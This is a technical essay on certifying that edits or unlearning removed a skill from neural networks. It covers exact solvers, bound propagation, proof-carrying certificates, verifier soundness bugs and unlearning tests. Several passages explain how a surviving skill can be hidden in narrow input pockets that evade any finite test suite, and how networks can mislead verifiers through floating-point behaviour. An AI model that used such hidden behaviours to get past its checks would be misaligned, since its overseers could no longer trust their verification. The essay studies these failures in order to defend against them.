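Let g be the edited network and R a box of inputs in which skill A fired before the edit. The removal claim is

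g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R.

Showing that skill B is preserved requires two claims, one for a box of inputs where B should fire and one for a box where it shouldn't. A certificate is a proof that a claim has no counterexample. To certify removal, a prover shows that no x in R has g_A(x) > 0. If such an x exists, the prover can return it as evidence that the removal failed.

The certified radius is how far the box R can grow before the claim fails. Enlarging R by ε moves every side outwards by ε, stopping at the edges of the input domain. A claim that holds on a large box also holds on every smaller box inside it, so binary search finds the radius. Finding a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes at most 12 queries to the prover.

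The radius for a preservation claim can be too large. In one such claim, B fires whenever x₁ is between 0.6 and 1. Enlarging this box by more than 0.1 would include inputs below 0.5, where B should not fire, so a correct network can't exceed a radius of 0.1. The two toy networks reached 0.0996 and 0.0961 after ablation. The radius measures the distance from the box to the network's own decision boundary, so both thresholds are within 0.004 of 0.5. Removal has no such limit, because a removed skill should fire nowhere. In both networks, the removal claim held up to the largest enlargement tried.

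### A skill that survives between the test points

Suppose R covers values of x₀ from 0.6 to 1, and a tester tries 0.600, 0.602, 0.604 and so on. A network can hide a surviving skill between two of these points with three ReLU neurons, combined as

tent(x₀) = β[ReLU(x₀ − (c − w)) − 2 ReLU(x₀ − c) + ReLU(x₀ − (c + w))].

Below c − w, all three neurons are off and the tent is zero. At c − w, the first neuron turns on and the tent rises with slope β. At c, the second neuron changes the slope to −β, and at c + w the third makes the tent flat again, at exactly zero. The tent is therefore a narrow bump of height βw.

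With c = 0.701, w = 0.0006 and β = 1,000, the bump is 0.6 high, and we lower the output for skill A by half of that, 0.3. Before the edit, A's ordinary neurons produce outputs so large that the bump and the offset make no difference. Ablating those neurons leaves only tent(x₀) − 0.3. This is −0.3 at the test points 0.700 and 0.702, so the skill seems to be gone. But it is positive everywhere between 0.7007 and 0.7013, and reaches 0.3 at 0.701.

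The same construction works against any finite list of tests. The test inputs have finitely many values of x₀, so they always leave a gap in the interval, and the bump can be made narrow enough to fit inside it. Skill B doesn't use the three neurons, so both preservation claims remain true and the edit would pass even a perfect check of preservation.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the procedure is deterministic. If it approves a network from which an edit has really removed the skill, we can add a bump to that network that avoids every input the procedure tried and is tall enough to lift the output above zero. On the altered network, the procedure gets the same first result, so it chooses the same second input, and so on until it approves this network too. A deterministic procedure that makes finitely many queries must therefore either reject every edit or approve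 some edit that left the skill in place.

Uddin and colleagues built such a network, with a band 0.0006 wide where the skill survived. The network passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points spaced 0.002 apart and on 300 random inputs. The prover confirmed that the edit preserved B, then refuted the removal claim by returning an input in the band.

### Surviving pockets in ordinarily trained networks

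A bump can arise without anyone planting it. Uddin and colleagues searched 80 trained networks for each number of inputs from two to five, looking for edits that passed every test but failed the proof. They found three, all among the 160 networks with four or five inputs. Each edit had passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the preservation checks. If the number of inputs made no difference, all three would fall in that half of the sample about one time in eight, so these results don't establish that the problem grows with the number of inputs.

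The surviving pockets were too small to measure directly. Two million random inputs all missed them, which puts their size below 1.5 millionths of the domain with 95 per cent confidence. If a pocket fills a fraction p of the domain, m independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ ≥ 1 − mp.

For p = 0.0000015 and m = 1,000, the chance of missing the pocket is 99.85 per cent, and it is higher for smaller pockets. The planted band in the numerical example fills 0.15 per cent of its box, and 1,000 random tests would miss it only 22 per cent of the time, so random testing does find pockets that aren't too small.

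If a skill survives in one millionth of the input region, whether that matters depends on who supplies the inputs. Random inputs would almost never land there, but an attacker who has the weights can run the same prover to find an input where the skill survives.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random and adapt as they go, because the argument relies on the tester repeating the same queries, and a random tester might hit the bump on a second run. But a weaker conclusion still holds. If we divide the box into a million strips and the tester makes 1,000 queries, there is at least one strip where the chance of any query landing is at most one in a thousand. Someone who knew the tester's method, but not its random choices, could put the bump there and escape detection at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Random tests can still support a statistical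 claim about how large a pocket might be, as in Asiaee's framework.

The theorem also does not cover analysis of the weights. In the numerical example, the edited output is piecewise linear and changes slope only at 0.7004, 0.7010 and 0.7016, where the three neurons switch on. Its maximum must be at one of these points or at one of the two endpoints, so someone who reads the weights can settle the removal claim by computing five values. A grid of 40,401 points had failed to settle a similar claim.

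A finite grid of tests would also be enough if the output's slope were limited. If the slope never exceeds 1,000, an output of −0.3 at a test point rules out survivors within 0.0003 of that point, so tests 0.0006 apart would cover the whole interval. This works with one input, but with 448 inputs, even two values for each would require about 10¹³⁵ tests.

The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously. A model that accepts only finitely many inputs can in principle be tested on all of them. One of the transformers in the study adds two pairs of numbers modulo 5, so it has only 5⁴ = 625 possible input sequences before noise is added. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token prompts, which is too many to test.

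### Exact search and sound bounds

The exact prover in these experiments is Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Uddin and colleagues enter each weight as an exact fraction and each ReLU as two cases, on and off. The last condition is that the removed skill fires on some input in the box. If the solver proves that the conditions have no solution, the skill does not fire anywhere in the box, assuming that the solver has no bug and that rounding in the running network stays within a small margin.

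For a transformer, the region has to include every sequence of tokens, together with small changes to their embeddings. Uddin and colleagues found that treating each token as a separate choice took too long at every size they tried, so they let each position hold any weighted average of the token embeddings. This larger region contains every real sequence, so a proof for it covers them all. However, the solver may find an apparent failure at a blend of tokens that doesn't match any real sequence.

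The exact method is too slow for all but tiny models. For an unedited transformer with one attention head, six tokens and embeddings of eight numbers, proving a claim about skill A took 40 seconds without noise and 230 seconds with it. With embeddings of 12 numbers, the version with noise exceeded the 300-second limit. With eight tokens, the weighted averages made the result inconclusive.

Standard transformers use exponentials and divisions, which Z3's linear arithmetic can't express exactly, so the study uses bound propagation for them. This method computes a guaranteed lower and upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. If the upper limit on skill A's output is at most zero, the removal claim holds.

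Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how such limits become too loose. Let x₁ and x₂ vary between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes y₁ + y₂. A method that tracks only these two ranges can bound the sum only between −4 and 4, but the sum equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The method therefore can't prove that the sum never exceeds 3, although this is true.

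A better method, CROWN, keeps limits in the form of linear formulas in the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel and it finds the correct range. It still has to approximate each ReLU whose input z might be positive or negative. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z between −2 and 2 this line is z/2 + 1, which is too high by 1 when z is 0. Such errors accumulate over many neurons. Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning it never proves a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

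Dividing the problem into cases reduces the error, because a ReLU known to be on or off needs no approximation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes another option, which is to split the input box into smaller boxes and compute new bounds for each. Repeated splitting can eventually settle a claim, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

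### Radii for toy networks and transformers

| Edited network | Prover | Numbers that vary | Removal radius | Preservation radius before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, separate skills | Exact | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Toy, entangled skills | Exact | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0961 | 0.0961 |
| Two hidden layers | Exact | 3 | at least 0.5 | 0.0938 | 0.0742 |
| Threshold-gate transformer | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0344 | 0.0125 |
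| Softmax transformer | Bounds | 448 | at least 0.0091 | not reported | at least 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The threshold-gate transformer has two attention heads and eight-dimensional embeddings, and uses on-off gates so that Z3 can represent it exactly. The skill removed from it depends on one head and three feed-forward neurons together. Switching off only the heads, or only the feed-forward part, did not remove the skill. Ablating the whole group did, but also cut skill B's radius by almost two thirds. A test on clean inputs would have shown that B still worked, but not how much closer it was to failing.

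The softmax transformer is a standard one with two layers, four heads per layer and 64-dimensional embeddings. Uddin and colleagues found no separate set of components responsible for skill A, so they disabled attention at particular positions instead. Accuracy on A fell to chance and accuracy on B stayed at 100 per cent.

Bound propagation gives only a lower limit on the radius, so they also searched for failures with a gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that brings the claim closest to failing. The attack first broke the removal claim at a radius of 0.03, so the true radius lies between 0.0091 and 0.03. For the two preservation claims, the ranges are 0.0079 to 0.05 and 0.0098 to 0.1. On the toy network with separate skills, where both provers work, bound propagation gave the same radii as the exact solver, but this is weak evidence that its limits are close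 to the true radii on a transformer.

### Removal is not the same as ignoring the input

After a certified removal, the output for A never rises above zero, but it may still vary with the input that used to trigger the skill. Suppose the output is −12 when x₀ is 0 and −2 when x₀ is 1. The skill never fires, but anyone who sees the raw output can work out x₀. Adding 7 to the output would bring the skill back, because the two values would become −5 and 5.

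Uddin and colleagues measure this dependence as certified influence. They put two copies of the edited network into one query, with inputs x and y that agree in everything except the forbidden input. The solver then searches for a pair with

|g_A(x) − g_A(y)| > κ.

If no such pair exists, changing the forbidden input alone can't move the output by more than κ. A binary search finds the smallest κ for which this holds.

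In the toy network with separate skills, ablation reduced the influence of x₀ from 22 to less than 0.001. In the entangled network, it fell only from 63 to 10, even though the removal claim was true over the whole domain. In the network with the planted bump, the influence was 0.60, the height of the bump.

For the threshold-gate transformer, the influence was exactly zero, even at radii too large for the removal claim to hold. Noise in the embeddings can push the output above zero at those radii, but it does so regardless of the forbidden tokens. Zero influence therefore doesn't imply removal either, and a user who wants both properties has to prove each separately.

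Zero influence also applies only to the output named in the query. Other activations may still contain the forbidden information, and further training could connect them to the output again. The output can also still predict the forbidden input when the two have a common cause. For example, a score that is unaffected by chest tubes but rises when a lung has collapsed will still be higher, on average, for patients with a tube.

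### Ablation and steering

Steering these networks amounts to changing the biases of their hidden neurons, so the provers work on a steered network as on any ordinary network. Uddin and colleagues use this to compare steering with ablation exactly in networks with one hidden layer.

Suppose steering lowers the input of every neuron in a circuit C by a dose s. If pⱼ(x) is neuron j's input before the edit and aⱼ is its weight in the output, then

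steered output = ablated output + Σ aⱼ ReLU(pⱼ(x) − s),

where the sum runs over the neurons in C. Once s is at least as large as every pⱼ(x), all the terms in the sum are zero and steering has the same effect as ablation.

A skill removed at one dose can return at a larger one. Take three neurons with constant inputs 1, 2 and 3, output weights 4, −4 and 2, and an offset of −1. Without an edit, the output is 4 − 8 + 6 − 1 = 1, so the skill fires. At dose 1 the output is 0 − 4 + 4 − 1 = −1, so the skill is gone. At dose 2 only the third neuron is still active and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the skill returns. At dose 3 it disappears again. A certificate for one dose therefore doesn't automatically cover larger ones, unless every neuron in the circuit has a non-negative weight in the output.

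The usual steering vector, a difference between average activations, changes many neurons at once, including those that other skills use. The output for B therefore shifts in proportion to the dose until some neuron switches on or off. If B's output is 3 and each unit of dose lowers it by 0.5, a dose of 6 brings it to zero. In the toy network with separate skills, B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at dose 4 and 0.0656 at dose 16, and the preservation claim failed at higher doses. In the threshold-gate transformer, no dose both removed A and preserved B.

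How much an edit harms B seems to depend more on whether it disturbs neurons that B relies on than on whether it zeroes or shifts them. Steering aimed only at A's own circuit left B's radius unchanged in both toy networks, as did ablation, but ablation damaged B's radius in the deeper network and in the threshold-gate transformer. These results support this distinction rather than the one Uddin and colleagues draw between surgical edits and steering.

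### How far the proofs reach

The softmax transformer's certificate covers a ball of radius 0.0091 around a prompt's embedding. Replacing one token with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times that radius, so the certificate covers no other prompt that a user could type. It protects only against tiny changes made directly to the embedding vectors. The exact proof for the threshold-gate transformer, however, covers every token sequence the model accepts.

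Bound propagation already works on much larger networks than these. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the questions about them allowed each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range.

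Transformers are harder to verify partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if x and y lie between −1 and 1, xy is at most x − y + 1. This bound is exact when x = −1, but at x = 1 and y = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1. A second bound, −x + y + 1, is exact at that point but poor elsewhere. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two to get tighter bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They tested models up to TinyBERT, a compressed language model, and describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

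Memory is another constraint. In an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, not counting the coefficients of the linear bounds. They split the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model, would still choose the same next token if each coordinate of the embeddings changed by up to 0.002. The choice held for 45 of 50 inputs against the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of the 50 against the full vocabulary. Their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest token, so here too the certified region contains no other prompt. The result is weaker than a proof because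 part of the error bound comes from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 2.

Their proofs for the first layer don't rely on sampling. On 60 prompts like those about Mary and John, they examined two heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified as detectors of repeated names. When each coordinate could change by 0.0005, the first head provably kept its attention on the same token in every prompt, but the second provably did so in only one. Ablating a head like the second might therefore give different results on slightly different inputs, which a study of single inputs would not reveal.

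Another approach is to verify a large model in pieces. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the difference between single components of language models and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. Their five models ranged in size from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. To cover a whole model, they propose proving a range of outputs for each block and checking that it fits inside the range of inputs assumed for the next block. If every range fits, the separate proofs combine into one. At present the ranges don't fit, and at layer 6 of GPT-2, for instance, the assumed input ranges were about five times too small.

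None of these proofs on larger networks concerns an edit. In principle, the same programs can analyse an edited network, since it is still a neural network. Certifying an edit to a pretrained language model would require an input region wide enough to contain the prompts that matter, and bounds that stay tight across that region through every layer.

### A skill that has no exact definition

Even with faster provers, certification would still need an exact specification of the skill. The skills in these experiments all have one. For example, a short program can decide whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks, or compute the sum of two numbers modulo 5. "Explains how to make a dangerous pathogen" has no such definition, and experts may disagree about whether a given answer qualifies. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't certify the removal of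 a real harmful skill until someone supplies a procedure for recognising it.

One could use a classifier's output as the specification and prove that the classifier never labels the edited model's output as harmful. Any mistakes the classifier makes would then carry over to the proof, just as errors in part-of-speech labels carry over to LEACE's certificate. If the classifier failed to recognise harmful instructions written as a poem, a model that produced them could still meet the specification.

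## Certificates that replay a measurement and certificates that contain a proof

Nobody has yet proved that an edit removed a skill from a full-size language model, but certificates for such models exist. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues them for models of up to about 3 billion parameters and cites proof-carrying code as its inspiration. These certificates contain measurements instead of proofs, and the checker confirms the measurements by repeating them.

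### A file of measurements and fingerprints

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. BlockCert runs the model on a set of prompts and records the activations that enter and leave a chosen block. It then builds a replacement block from tables of numbers, which a small Python program can run. The error at each token is the length of the difference between the replacement's output vector and the original's.

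The certificate is a text file that lists the largest error, the average error and several coverage scores. Activation coverage is the share of tokens whose error stays below a threshold such as 0.01. Loss coverage is the share of the model's prediction loss that comes from tokens the replacement hardly affects. In most experiments, a block counted as certified if its activation coverage was at least 0.94 and its loss coverage was at least 0.9. The file also contains a cryptographic hash of every table. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the table changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

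The verifier recomputes the fingerprints, repeats the measurements, and compares both with the file, allowing for small numerical differences. It also checks that the verdict follows from the scores and thresholds.

The replacement blocks are no simpler than the originals. In every experiment, Andric copied the original weights into the new format, so the errors come only from numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. High scores are therefore expected. One GPT-2 run, which certified every block it tested, used two prompts and had an average error of about 0.0000002. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the standard set had four short prompts totaling 90 tokens, and a harder set had ten prompts totaling 251 tokens.

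Such a record is a self-reported measurement that anyone can repeat. The fingerprints identify the files the measurement used, and repeating the measurement shows that nobody invented the numbers. The verifier should also run the public model to regenerate the original block's outputs. If the verifier read those outputs from the released files instead, someone could cheat by replacing them with the copy's own outputs and reporting an error of zero.

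Andric's results show why a repeatable measurement is useful. A summary table lists 0.0066 as the largest error for TinyLlama's block 5. But the block's activation coverage was about 0.95, so if the threshold was 0.01, about one token in twenty had an error above 0.01. The paper elsewhere reports a matching average error, so the table probably labels the average as the largest error. Anyone with the files can check by running the verifier.

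### A proved theorem with measured premises

BlockCert also includes a theorem about whole models. Andric proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem uses Lipschitz constants. A block has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance.

Suppose that the original and replacement versions of block i differ by at most εᵢ on every possible input, and that both have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. The theorem states that the final outputs of the two models then differ by at most

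Σ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

With two blocks, for example, the first introduces an error of up to ε₀. The second can multiply that error by up to L₁ and adds up to ε₁ of its own, so the total is at most L₁ε₀ + ε₁. If both errors are 0.01 and L₁ is 3, the bound is 0.04.

The theorem is correct, but its first premise covers every possible input, while Andric uses errors measured on a few prompts. The argument still works for those prompts if the Lipschitz constants are right, because the proof uses each block's error only at the activations that the original model produces. But anyone can run both models on those prompts and measure the final difference directly. The theorem would be useful for new prompts, but nobody has established a bound on the errors for them. Andric calls the result conditional and does not claim "a formal guarantee for all possible inputs of a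 real LLM".

Andric computed upper bounds between 160,000 and 600,000 on the Lipschitz constants of five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks. Part of each calculation holds only for inputs within distance 1 of a chosen point. Even if these five blocks were the whole model, the theorem would allow the first block's error of 0.002 to grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest difference Andric measured at any layer was 2.13.

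### The record of an edit

Andric used the same kind of file to document edits. One edit, which multiplied the feed-forward output of TinyLlama's block 15 by 0.33, was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. The test had 12 harmful and 12 harmless prompts, and a simple program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The original model refused none of the harmful requests. The edited model refused three and still answered all the harmless prompts.

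The certificate records the edit, a fingerprint of the prompts, and the scores before and after, so someone else can confirm that the result was three out of twelve. But this result is weak evidence that the edit helps. The two models differ on only three harmful prompts, and although the edited model does better on all three, that would happen one time in eight if the edit were equally likely to help or harm. Andric also tried five scaling factors on the same prompts before choosing this one.

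The file also records that the edit moved the model's final activations by a distance of at most 42.2 on the prompts tested. Uddin and colleagues object that we can infer nothing about the resulting behaviour from this distance. An edit may move the activations far without removing the skill, or damage another skill while moving them only slightly.

### Inequalities that contradict each other

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, and some network verifiers write theirs out in a form that a simple checker can confirm. The basic step is to show that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. Take

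x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1.

Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the third. Sometimes the inequalities need multipliers. If the third were 2x + 3y ≤ 4, the checker would multiply the first by 2 and the second by 3, then add them to get 2x + 3y ≥ 5, which contradicts the third. The witness is the list of multipliers, (2, 3, 1). The checker confirms that none is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining inequality, here 5 ≤ 4, is false.

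Farkas' lemma guarantees that every finite list of linear inequalities without a solution has such multipliers. As with odd cycles in graphs, the user needs only the easy converse, that a valid combination proves there is no solution. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

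Fixing every ReLU unit as on or off makes a network linear. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to make an existing verifier, Marabou, output proofs. Its example network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first unit computes f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second computes the output, ReLU(−2f₁). To prove that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the verifier assumes that some input puts it there and derives a contradiction in every case.

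| First unit | Second unit | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Being off requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| On | Off | The output is 0, but the assumption requires at least 0.25 |
| On | On | Being on requires −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, but this is at most −4 + 2 = −2 |

These cases form a tree. The verifier first splits on the state of the first unit, then splits the "on" branch on the state of the second. Each leaf, or end of a branch, holds the evidence for its contradiction. In the last row, the conditions are x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, and the multipliers 2, 2 and 1 combine them into −2 ≥ 0.

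The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and claim, that every split covers both states of a unit, and that the evidence at every leaf produces a contradiction. It must also check any shortcuts the verifier took, such as concluding that a unit's input can't exceed 5 because its output can't. Most of the verifier's work is choosing which units to split and searching for multipliers, and the checker does neither. A removal claim can be certified the same way, starting from the assumption that some input in the region triggers the removed skill.

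### How large the proofs are

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Marabou proved 113 claims about them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Writing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them.

The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because of rounding in the verifier. A general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic then settled each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds and found them all contradictory. The claims were right, but the checker revealed that part of the evidence for them was faulty.

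Memory can be a greater obstacle than time. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the same 180 questions on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. The original method ran out of memory on 57 of them. The average proof contained 302,021 lists of multipliers and took 66 seconds to check. Most of these lists justified shortcuts that no leaf depended on. Tracing which shortcuts each contradiction used and deleting the rest reduced the average to about 59,000 lists and 9 seconds. Also deleting shortcuts that a contradiction used but did not need reduced it to about 53,000 lists and 8 seconds. With the first step alone, the verifier never ran out of memory and proved 107 claims instead of 82, though it ran out of time on 29 questions. For a network with 1,750 units that recognises handwritten digits, checking an unpruned proof took 27 minutes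 on average, longer than the 21 minutes needed to answer a question. The most effective pruning reduced the checking time to about 4 minutes.

The checker in these experiments was an ordinary program that rounded its calculations. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker calculates without rounding, and they proved that whenever it accepts a list of multipliers, the corresponding inequalities have no solution. They also proved that each split covers every possibility and that the rules for shortcuts are valid, but left for later a single theorem combining these results for the whole program. The new checker took 106 seconds on average on proofs about a robot's navigation network, compared with 0.05 seconds for the old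 one.

### Verifiers that proved false claims

Verifiers have certified claims that were false. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proving every claim in a set about vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The organisers had no easy way to notice, because no competing tool had found a counterexample to any of the claims.

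Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for such errors, *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong answer at chosen inputs and the right answer everywhere around them. They kept only the 206 wrong answers that strong attacks failed to find. One of these attacks started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps from each. In the two networks they examined more closely, moving a planted input by less than 0.001 on average restored the right answer. Each wrong answer they kept makes one claim in the test false, so a verifier that reports a proof of that claim must have a bug. The test also includes claims with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume every claim is false.

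Three of the four verifiers tested reported proofs of false claims. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 19 of 20 false claims about vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. On one of these networks, both tools reported proofs of all nine false claims. Their agreement was no safeguard because both relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring patches in these networks never overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the benchmark joined the annual competition in 2025.

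A proof file would have exposed the pooling bug only if the checker had translated the network into equations independently. If the faulty code had also produced the equations, the proof could have been valid but for a different network. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base, as is Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the 2022 version starts recording its proof.

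The same caution applies to certified edits. Uddin and colleagues used auto_LiRPA for their softmax transformer, which has no pooling layers, so this bug gives no reason to doubt their results. Others can rerun the calculation with the released code, but that would reproduce any bug in the library.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

Even a perfect verifier usually proves something about a network that calculates with exact numbers, while the network that runs on a computer rounds after almost every operation. Suppose the output for a removed skill is

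0.5 − ((10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶).

The exact value is −0.5, so a proof that the skill doesn't fire would be correct. But standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. The inner bracket then becomes zero, the output is 0.5, and the skill fires. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers before adding 1, the output is −0.5. Hardware and software often order such sums for speed, so the same weights can behave differently on two machines.

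An attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested in the paper. A checker with exact arithmetic, like the one in Imandra, removes rounding errors from the proof, but the network still makes them when it runs.

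One remedy for rounding error is to prove each claim with a margin larger than the error. Uddin and colleagues calculated that rounding could change the outputs of their exactly verified models by at most about 10⁻¹³. For the toy network, they proved the claims again with a margin of 10⁻⁹, so that the removed skill's output stays at least that far below zero. For the threshold-gate transformer, they used 10⁻⁶. Both margins are far larger than the possible rounding error, so the claims also hold for the programs that run. Without a margin, a claim that is true of the exact network can fail when the program runs. In one constructed case, the solver correctly proved such a claim, but the running program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region.

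The required slack depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The bound is for 64-bit numbers, which have 53 binary digits of precision. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning have 24, so each rounding error can be about 2²⁹, or 500 million, times as large. The bound would rise to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than either margin, and the proofs would need more slack. A certificate should therefore specify the arithmetic it covers. *TorchLean* (2026), which defines neural networks inside Lean, makes this explicit by separating the rounding rules used in proofs from the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network, and by marking where a result starts to depend on trusting the machine. A full version of α,β-CROWN inside Lean is still under construction.

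### Cheaper proofs and the statements they prove

Finding and writing proofs has traditionally been the laborious part of this approach, and AI is making it much easier. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years. As in proof-carrying code, the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof, because a proof checker examines it.

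The same division of labour could help with edited networks. An AI system might find shorter case trees, tighter bounds or a complete soundness proof for a checker. But it can't prove that a skill was removed until someone has defined that skill. The properties people want to prove about software are often much easier to define. One of the 123 results states that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The rules of the programming language define a memory error, and a reader can see from the statement that it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. No comparable rules define a harmful skill. An AI system could write a definition too, and a proof checker could confirm that the edited model satisfies it, but people would still have to judge whether the definition excludes the behaviour they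 are worried about.

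## Unlearned facts compared with a model that never learned them

Unlearning can be specified without an exact definition of a harmful skill, which nobody has. If the aim is to remove the influence of certain training data, the edited model should behave like a reference model retrained from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so developers rely on substitute tests. Yang and Yeung (2026) examined several of these tests in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, using models small enough to retrain.

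### Invented facts in small models

The experiment used nine open language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each was trained a little further on eight invented facts mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. The task was to make this "injected" model forget four of the facts and keep the other four. The retrained reference was made by repeating the extra training without the four facts to be forgotten. Five random seeds for each model gave 45 cases.

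The model had to keep some of the facts it learned in the extra training. Otherwise, restoring the base model from before that training would have counted as perfect unlearning.

Yang and Yeung applied four or five unlearning methods to each injected model, with each method at four settings, which produced 820 candidates. Some methods train the model on questions about the facts, for example to make the right answers less likely. Others change the weights directly, for example by subtracting the weight change produced by learning the facts.

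Knowledge of a fact was measured by the model's loss on it, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The unit is the nat. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 1 per cent gives 4.6 nats. Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

A common test compares a candidate model with a reference model that never learned the facts, using the phrasings from training. Candidates that passed this test retained the facts in other phrasings. Their average loss there was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which makes the correct answer about 17 times as probable. Fact edits had the same problem when their developers scored them on the prompts used to make the edits. Even a comparison with the right reference model can mislead if it uses the questions that the unlearning method trained on.

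### Control facts and the power of a test

Yang and Yeung designed a screen for retained knowledge that doesn't need the reference. It uses new phrasings and a set of control facts, invented facts of the same kind that no model was trained on. For each fact, the tester subtracts the base model's loss from the candidate's. If the candidate has forgotten the four facts, these differences should look like those for the control facts. If they are clearly lower, the screen excludes the candidate. Without the control facts, a badly damaged model could appear to have forgotten the four facts because its loss is high on everything.

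The first version of the screen used four control facts, too few to exclude any candidate. The screen ranks the differences for the four forgotten facts and the four control facts from lowest to highest. The forgotten facts can occupy 70 possible sets of four ranks, all equally likely if the candidate retains nothing. The strongest possible evidence of retention is that the forgotten facts have the four lowest ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Because the screen tests up to 20 candidates per case, it has to correct for multiple tests, and the correction excludes no candidate unless at least one p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. All 820 candidates therefore passed, as would a candidate that retained every fact perfectly.

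With 16 control facts, there are 4,845 ways to choose four forgotten facts from the total of 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. This version excluded 498 candidates. Eight control facts would have been just enough, since the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/495, or about 0.0020. Adding control facts takes little work because the tester only has to run the models on a few more questions, whereas adding facts to forget would change the training.

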